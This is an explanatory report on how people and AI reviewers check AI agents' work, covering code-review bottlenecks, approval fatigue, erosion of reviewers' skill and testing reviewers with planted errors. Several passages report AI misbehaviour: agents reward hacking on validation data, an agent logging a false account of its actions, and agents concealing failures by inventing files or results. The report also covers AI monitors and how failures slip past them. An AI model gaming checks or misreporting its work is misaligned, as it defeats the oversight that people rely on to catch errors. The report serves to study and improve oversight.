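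Clear instructions also seem to help. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely broke the rules when the instructions explicitly prohibited reward hacking. The news site could easily add this prohibition to its agent's instructions.

Bertran and colleagues offer a test that doesn't involve reading the transcript. A model summarises the agent's method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent has to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. Such a short summary can be enough because the fresh agent already knows standard techniques. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, 16 tokens were enough. Gains that came from exploiting the validation data disappeared in the reproduction. The test caught every checkpoint with such gains and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. It probably wouldn't catch test examples hidden in the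 training data, because the fresh agent would train on them too.

### What a second AI reviewer finds

An AI reviewer can also examine the work itself and report its defects. In AutoBenchmark, the system that builds sets of test tasks, AI judges found defects that could not be detected from the solvers' scores. Notes in one version's files gave away the answers, so solvers scored nearly full marks and the tasks looked easy. Another version cited a textbook chapter, but the saved file was a copy of a university's home page.

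The judges' verdicts also changed which versions the agent built on. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest solver score so far, 47.4, which would normally have made it the best, but the judges rejected it because its tasks weren't feasible. The agent went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had a benchmark that passed every check and had a score of 43.5. Li and colleagues don't report how many defects the judges missed, and the judges ran on the same model that wrote the tasks.

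AI reviewers can find ordinary bugs too. In the system described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a second agent corrected 14 hidden bugs the first time it ran. One of them would have left an eight-GPU training job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours. But the main agent never questioned whether its metric measured the right thing. People had to catch problems with the metric by checking results between runs, and the researchers concluded that the system could not run entirely without human involvement.

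Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer retrospectively on its own software and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. The test is useful because the bugs were real and had escaped the company's existing checks. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and it sells the model that did the reviewing. It also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting Claude's errors than at spotting people's.

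LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the result needs some caution.

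Many of the organisations in the 47% still use human reviewers. In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, so at least 29% of respondents must have given both answers. About three quarters said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which protects against false alarms but not against errors the AI reviewer misses. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, which is how a team would learn about the missed errors.

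### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family may together miss almost as much as either one alone, because they share an architecture, training data and training rewards. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can also only check the code against itself.

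Models also tend to rate their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten leading models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. This suggests giving the work to a reviewer in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it.

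However, a fresh session may not be enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6. When the same model reviewed this work, it scored an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not significant. Different models found somewhat different errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

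Some of that advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On a nearly complete set of the same material, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, and the mixed pair's small lead over them was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing itself. The models also missed many of the same errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, fewer than the 96 or so expected if their successes had been independent.

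Song's numbers are rough. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The reported 56.7% also comes from one of the better pairings. Other combinations of the same runs found between 44.7% and 56.7%. All the material was in Korean, and the models tested are now several generations old.

A second model can make the work worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed both their own solutions and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final program.

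| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When Codex reviewed drafts, it improved its own but made Claude's worse. In the cases the researchers read closely, harmful reviews tended to replace a working solution with a new one, while helpful reviews fixed a small flaw. Claude was the stronger programmer in this test, so the results fit the view that a reviewer's skill matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change. A team could also limit the reviewer to reporting problems and have the writer or an engineer fix them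 and rerun the tests.

Choosing two strong models as reviewers has a drawback, because their errors tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Song notes that on one set of multiple-choice tests in that research, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong answers, they would match 33% of the time.

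Adding more models doesn't necessarily make a check more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

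Shared blind spots matter less when the reviewer can compare the work with something outside the models. *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, The Decoder's article on a report by OpenAI and academic partners, describes eight projects in which agents updated or rewrote scientific software. Philip Ewels, who led one of the projects, calls agents "confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". He never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work, and built a separate set of tests instead.

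In another project, an agent rewrote a statistics package. The new version ran faster, produced plausible output and passed tests comparing its results with the original's. The researchers found a bug in one method only when they ran the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers. The news site can do a similar check. It can give an AI reviewer its written definition of abuse and a few hundred comments that people labelled without AI help, then ask for a list of every comment where the new filter's label differs from the human one.

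## Keeping reviewers able to review

After an AI reviewer lists the comments on which the filter and the human labels differ, someone still has to read the list. The same few people may also be approving code changes and launch proposals. They have limited time, their attention fades over a long run of approvals, and they may lose skills they no longer practise. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, where agents are already common.

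### What happened to code review at 655 firms

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change joins the main code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happens to this step when a company adopts AI coding tools. They used records from Jellyfish, which tracks the work of engineering teams for its clients. The records cover code changes, meetings and the progress of tasks in Jira, a program for managing work. The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

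The method depends on firms having adopted the tools at different times. Suppose firm A adopts agents in January and firm B in July. If A's pull requests rise from 100 a week to 140 by the spring while B's rise from 100 to 104, the estimated effect of the agents is 36 a week, because A's would have risen by roughly as much as B's without them. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at similar rates. Chen and Stratton argue that they would, because adoption dates depend on legal approval, security checks and trials, which take longer at some firms for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with growth. The comparison is also harder late in the period, when few firms were still without agents. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms in the August version had adopted them by the end.

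The November estimates differ from those in the August version, which most press coverage describes.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49%, from submission to merging | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | No significant rise; a gain above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

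TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the August increase in review time as a rise from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The claim that agents bring no significant gain in finished software also comes from the August version. The November estimate of 13.7% is above the August version's upper limit, so the true figure is still uncertain, but in both versions finished work grew much less than code.

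Woodruff, who writes a newsletter on software design, thinks the gap shows that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. Consistent with this, reported bugs per developer did not rise significantly, and in the August version reviewers returned almost twice as large a share of pull requests for correction. But the bug counts come from Jira reports, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff also suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

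Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that AI increases the writing of code more than the release of software. They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. In the standard formula, if AI and people start out contributing equally, a value of 0.25 gives

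output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A and H are the AI's and people's effort relative to the starting level. Doubling A raises output by about 21%. However large A becomes, output can't rise by more than 26% unless people also do more.

### How a backlog grows

A queue can become a problem before reviewers run out of time. Suppose the news site's engineers can review 50 changes a week. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from submission to verdict, in weeks:

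time = 1 / (r − a)

Here r is the number of changes the engineers can review in a week and a is the number that arrive.

| Changes submitted per week | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 40 | Half a working day |
| 45 | One working day |
| 48 | Two and a half working days |
| 49 | One working week |
| 54 | Keeps growing |

An increase from 40 to 54 submissions a week is 35%, about the same as the rise in pull requests in the November estimates. The engineers would then fall behind by four changes a week. After six months, 104 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait about two weeks for review. If each change also took a fifth longer to review, the engineers could handle only about 42 a week, and the backlog after six months would be about 320.

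The firms in the study avoided this outcome partly by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If each review took no longer than before, that much extra labour would let the engineers in the example review about 72 changes a week, more than enough to handle 54. Waiting times at the real firms rose anyway, probably because the agents' changes needed more work.

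Hiring outsiders wouldn't quickly fix the shortage. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. The news site would have the same problem, since only two or three people there may understand why the filter's training data contain so many comments from blocked users. AI reviewers had not taken over much of the reviewing either. By March 2026, 80% of the firms in the August version used some AI review tool, but AI wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests.

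### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can also clear a queue by reading less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that told its engineers to double their output. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and doubled their old rate only after about nine months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

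Reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, wrote more comments on each change. Woodruff had claimed that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading their paper. The company in the other study had an explicit output target, which could explain the difference, but one company is too little evidence to be sure. Approval without comment also doesn't always indicate neglect, since a good change may need no comments.

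Evidence from public projects on GitHub is mixed too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests got a review less often than people's, though the gap was narrowing. Projects also merged agents' pull requests faster in every month of the study. Reviewers may have been less careful, or agents may have submitted simpler changes.

Agents ask for approval at the end of their work and also during it, for example before running a command or deleting a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They explain it with a psychological theory that separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions trigger fast thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A reviewer who has approved forty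 harmless file edits will probably approve the forty-first in the same way, even if it overwrites the test labels.

Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of this problem but give no approval rates. An approval rate alone would show little about whether reviewers read the requests. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and two are harmful, a careful reviewer approves 99% of them, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. Decision time is more informative. If a reviewer's decisions get faster while the agent's requests stay just as complicated, the reviewer may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking decision time, but warn that this amounts to workplace surveillance and that managers could turn it into a performance target, after which reviewers might just wait before clicking.

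### What people overlook in an agent's work

An attentive reviewer may still not understand what the agent did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them daily. They found four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and instructions before giving the agent a task
- working out a plan with the agent
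- watching the agent as it works
- reviewing the result

The developers wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, so they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues add, from the same interviews, that developers trusted the agent to follow its plan, and that feeling distant from the code they had to review made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

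Each of these shortcuts can miss ordinary errors. If the news site's agent writes both a data-cleaning script and its tests, a misunderstanding about which comments to delete will probably appear in both, and the tests will pass. Even if the plan excludes test comments from the training data, a faulty script can let them in. Reviewers are most tempted to take these shortcuts when they are busy, which is when agents have produced the most code.

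The interviews record what developers remembered and were willing to describe, and did not measure how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users, and expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

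Errors were easier to count in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The interface shows the agent's plan, its actions, summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, used it to run three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any point.

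| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes for a family | 10 of 12 |

Many of the mistakes were small. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, though the section's heading was visible on the page. Participants also found the record tedious and repetitive to read, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else.

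The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished task on another group of twelve people: a flowchart of the process, an answer with citations attached, and a "specification" of what the task required. People found the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a bad one, and the flowchart made the sequence more prominent than the details.

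In the last study, the researchers used their earlier findings to design a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the old design (Hedges' g = −0.65), but their final accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few people, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. The rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to be cautious about any summary that makes review feel easier, because reviewers who feel sure may stop checking.

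### Whether overseeing an agent erodes skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" is that the more an automatic system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. This applies to comment moderation as well as autopilots. Suppose the news site's agent decides 99% of reported comments and sends the strangest 1% to a moderator. Moderators used to learn what ordinary abuse looked like from the 99% and judge the strange cases against it, but they would no longer see those comments.

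Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People maintain skills such as looking for evidence and considering other explanations by using them, and an agent gives them fewer chances to do so. As those skills weaken, reviewers rely more on how convincing the output looks. If developers then train the agent on reviewers' approvals, it learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

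Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Several of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is accurate. That is good evidence that reviewers use poor shortcuts, but not that supervising agents made them do so. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. Essay writing is also quite different from reviewing an agent's work, and brain connectivity does not measure how many errors a person would catch.

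Some evidence suggests that programmers are getting less practice writing code. TechRadar's *AI made coding faster. It didn’t make software simpler* describes a 2025 Tilburg University study of thousands of open-source projects. After AI coding tools arrived, experienced developers spent more time reviewing and wrote nearly 20% less code themselves. The article does not report whether they became worse at reviewing or writing code. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test.

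They present the loop through training as a possibility, not a finding. The nearest thing to evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment on training for human approval, but bugs in its code weaken it. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that agents could learn which failures a person is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or unsupported results. Predicting where the reviewer won't look and choosing what to hide on that basis would be a further step.

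They consider three objections to their argument. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. The Grunde-McLaughlin participants had never used Magentic-UI, so their errors may partly be due to inexperience.

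Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that tired reviewers can't use explanations well and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. The new Magentic-UI design supports their argument, since people using it became faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as training makes AI systems more reliable and better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that rules such as the EU's AI Act require oversight now. They add that people rate agreeable, confident answers highly even when those answers discourage scrutiny. Training on such ratings can't guarantee that systems will no longer need human checks.

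### Remedies

Few of the proposed remedies have faced a test with people supervising agents.

| Remedy | What it is meant to protect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better placed approvals | Time and attention | Routing has cut human labelling work; for agents' other actions, practitioners' accounts |
| Summaries with evidence attached | Understanding | One small experiment found faster review, little change in accuracy and more misplaced confidence |
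| Rotation and breaks | Attention | Research on other kinds of work |
| Regular unaided work | Skill | Research on other kinds of work |
| A cap on proposals | Time | Queue arithmetic |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend presenting related actions as one batch, which reduces the number of approvals. A batch of forty file edits that serve one purpose is easier to judge than forty separate requests, because the reviewer can see whether the edits fit together. A single approval that covers many actions is riskier, so the batch should contain nothing irreversible.

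Another option is to move approval earlier. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team whose agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. For large features, people review a written specification, ideally with sketches of the screens, before the agents split the work into small pieces. Each feature has a switch that can turn it off. Cate expected November's output to be roughly double that of September or October, but the account covers output, not errors, and the team made other changes at the same time. Reviewing a specification also doesn't show whether the agents followed it.

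Summaries are worth improving despite their mixed results, because nobody can read every log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that reviewers also need to know what is missing, such as things the agent searched for and didn't find, sources it never opened, and small decisions that affected the result. A summary on the news site might read "removed 1,204 near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.9 that I chose; did not check comments in Welsh", with a link to the command and twenty of the removed comments. The reviewer could then question the threshold or open the comments, which they couldn't do if the summary only read "cleaned the training data".

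Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before their attention flags. Supervisors of long-running agents can also work in shifts, so that nobody has to stay alert for a whole day. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on research into fatigue and automation. Rotation takes extra time on a small team, because a reviewer who moves to unfamiliar code has to learn it first. In Chen and Stratton's data, most reviews came from people who already knew the code.

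Regular unaided work need not take long. If each of the news site's moderators labels 50 raw comments a week without seeing the agent's answers, at 30 seconds each, they each spend 25 minutes. The moderators keep practising on ordinary comments, and the site gets fresh, independent labels for testing the filter. Engineers could fix one small bug a week by hand. We don't know whether 25 minutes a week is enough to maintain skill, so the team should track whether moderators agree with each other less over the months.

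A cap on proposals follows from the queue calculation. If reviewers can handle 50 changes a week, a limit of 45 keeps the average wait at about a day. The agents can keep experimenting, but they must choose which results to submit, or combine related ones. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code and limiting the size of each change. Without a size limit, a team could meet the cap with enormous pull requests. Pausing new work had a similar effect for Cate, who found it much easier while travelling to see which tasks had stalled when nearly done.

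Incentives can undo any of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. An engineer, one of 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed, said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code after such code caused outages. That rule puts an experienced person in charge but gives the most work to the reviewers who are hardest to replace.

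Pressure to shorten review will probably grow. In a simulation in the November version, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. These are projections, but Woodruff expects managers to read them as a reason to demand faster approvals. A team could respond by making changes smaller and giving reviewers clearer evidence, or by letting a model approve another model's work and setting a target for merge time. Either would shorten the measured wait, so the team would have to test what its reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors, to find out whether they still understand what they approve.

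## Testing whether the human check works, and who answers for it

To find out what human reviewers catch, a team has to measure their error rate, as it would for any other component of the pipeline. Smaller changes and shorter queues don't prove that reviewers catch more errors.

Few organisations seem to test whether human review works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Outside testers have planted failures in real transcripts to see what such monitors miss, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review the flagged cases. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) about an experiment with education experts complains that the value of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

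### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a team places among the items under review to measure how often reviewers notice it. Airport security in the United States projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags. American clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples.

**Choosing the mistakes.** Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. A test made up only of errors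 like confused digits would have greatly overstated their skill.

The planted errors should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, catching only a quarter to a third of each.

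To test its reviewers, the news site could take 50 comments with settled labels, give each the kind of wrong label its agent produces, and add them to the review queue over several weeks. The planted comments should look like everything else in the queue. Reviewers should know that the site plants errors, but not when. If one comment in 100 is planted, reviewers have to check 5,000 comments to produce 50 results, which takes about 42 hours at 30 seconds each.

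**Recording the results.** For each seed, the site records whether the reviewer caught it and whether the correction was right. To measure false alarms as well, it mixes in comments whose labels it knows to be correct. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score under that design.

The list of seeded errors and their correct labels should stay outside the review software. Decisions about seeded comments must not take effect, or the test could delete a reader's harmless post. A script should restore the correct labels and keep the data out of training until no seeded errors remain. Seeded bugs should go in a copy of the code that nobody can merge.

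### What 35 catches out of 50 mean

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of the 50 seeds, or 70%. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin, which the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, calculates as

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

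If the agent mislabels 4% of 10,000 comments, reviewers with a 70% catch rate find 280 of the 400 errors and leave 120. At the ends of the catch rate's interval, they would leave about 175 or 76. The finished data would have an error rate of 1.2%, give or take about half a point, assuming reviewers never change a correct label to a wrong one.

They probably do spoil some. Including false alarms, the share of errors left after review is

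e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose the reviewers wrongly changed 4 of 200 known-correct labels, so f is 2%. They would then add 192 errors to the 9,600 correct labels, leaving 312 errors in total, or 3.1%. Review would still help, but much less than the catch rate suggests.

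In this example, review stops helping once f passes 2.9% (0.04 × 0.70 / 0.96). The interval for 4 out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5%, so reviewers could still be making the data worse. The site could test more known-correct labels or have a second person confirm each change.

A team should also plant some errors upstream of any software that decides what reviewers see. If a monitor sends 60% of errors to reviewers and they catch 70% of those, the whole process catches only 42%. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the share of planted errors that get past both the monitor and the reviewers. They warn that such tests plausibly overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

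### Approval rates, review times and agreement

Most teams already have figures that look like evidence about reviewers, such as how often they override the agent. The override rate is

e × c + (1 − e) × f

One number can't reveal three unknowns. All the reviewers below approve 99% of 10,000 items.

| Agent's error rate | What the reviewer does | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Catches every error, with no false alarms | 0 |
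| 5% | Catches one error in five, with no false alarms | 400 |
| 5% | Rejects one item in 100 at random | 590 |

*EduPanel* (2026) shows that overrides can reveal little about whether reviewers are catching errors. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They revised 17% of the correct ratings and 21% of the planted errors. When asked directly whether they agreed with the AI, they caught 44% of the errors, with 10% false alarms. They also caught large errors more often than small ones. Changes in the override rate can still be useful. If the rate halves in a week when the agent hasn't changed, somebody should find out why.

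Unusually fast decisions can indicate approval fatigue, but a normal review time is not evidence of a good review. In the emissions experiment, annotators spent 55 seconds on average whether or not they judged correctly. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower annotators did somewhat better after Beck and colleagues adjusted for annotators' backgrounds and attitudes.

Time is more useful for measuring how long a known problem lasts. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

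High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they caught the errors, because they also agree when they all miss them. Their confidence is no better a guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of tests that could reveal the particular fault.

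### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. They missed about four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one as when 50% did. In a later study of a baggage-screening game (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*), players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

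Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well people tell targets from non-targets) from criterion (how much evidence people want before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them (g = −1.80), while sensitivity hardly changed (g = 0.13, not distinguishable from zero). A moderator who has just seen 300 correct labels can still recognise a threat but may need a more blatant one before objecting. The real shift in criterion may be smaller than the pooled figure, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

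Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses among their 60 participants to drifting attention. In some tasks, people instead press the "nothing here" key out of habit, and catch their mistake if they have a chance to correct it. An "undo" button might therefore help moderators who label quickly.

These experiments used images, and evidence about people checking AI outputs is indirect. The study closest to a machine-learning pipeline is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed labels for pictures of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

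Experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* added AI advice to a face-matching task, in some cases with few mismatched faces. People did much worse whenever the advice was wrong, but the experiments didn't directly test whether rare AI errors are harder to catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewing AI-written drafts checked more when the researchers told it that errors were common. This is similar to the effect that rare errors might have on human reviewers, but it isn't evidence about people.

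If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, rates low enough to go unnoticed by someone reading one summary at a time. Suppose the news site's agent improves from a 5% error rate to 1%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. The error rate after review falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, but a team that assumed a constant catch rate would expect 0.3%.

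Seeded errors might also reduce the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches, and people found more of the real targets. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and it was largest for targets that resembled the seeds. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment with 290 people on a labelling platform, raising the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the real work but increased false alarms.

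Not every study found a benefit from inserting known cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the practice did no better than having two people read each scan. Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each item whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare.

A team therefore has to choose between seeding often, which may keep reviewers alert, and seeding at a low, steady rate, which gives a more realistic measurement. When seeds are frequent, the measured catch rate is that of reviewers who expect many errors, so a team that seeds heavily for a month and then stops shouldn't assume that the rate will last.

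### Comparing the reviewer, the agent and the two together

A reviewer can catch most seeds and the review can still not be worthwhile. To find out, the site needs to compare the person alone, the agent alone, and the person with the agent, as recommended earlier for choosing a decider. All three should handle the same items with settled answers, and no moderator should see the same comment twice. Suppose the results for 1,000 comments are as follows.

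| Arrangement | Wrong labels | Moderators' time |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator alone | 100 | 8.3 hours |
| Agent alone | 80 | None |
| Moderator with agent | 60 | 8.3 hours |

The combination is the most accurate, but whether it is worth the cost depends on what the site would otherwise use. Compared with moderators alone, it makes 40 fewer errors and takes no more of their time. Compared with the agent alone, it makes 20 fewer errors but adds $208 in moderator pay at $25 an hour, or about $10 for each error avoided. That is worth paying if a wrong label leaves a threat online, but not if it does only $2 of harm.

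The site can check whether the moderators' improvement could be due to chance by counting their disagreements with the agent, as it did when comparing two filters. If the moderators fixed 30 of the agent's errors and made 10 of its correct labels wrong, chance alone would produce a result at least that good in only about 1 in 1,000 tests.

A test of human review needs enough cases where the agent is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively. In the main set, 28 of 40 suggestions were right, so following every one would have given 70% accuracy. At those rates, the inexperienced readers would get about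 62% right overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), and the very experienced readers about 71%. The experiment first built trust with ten correct suggestions, and results with a real tool could differ.

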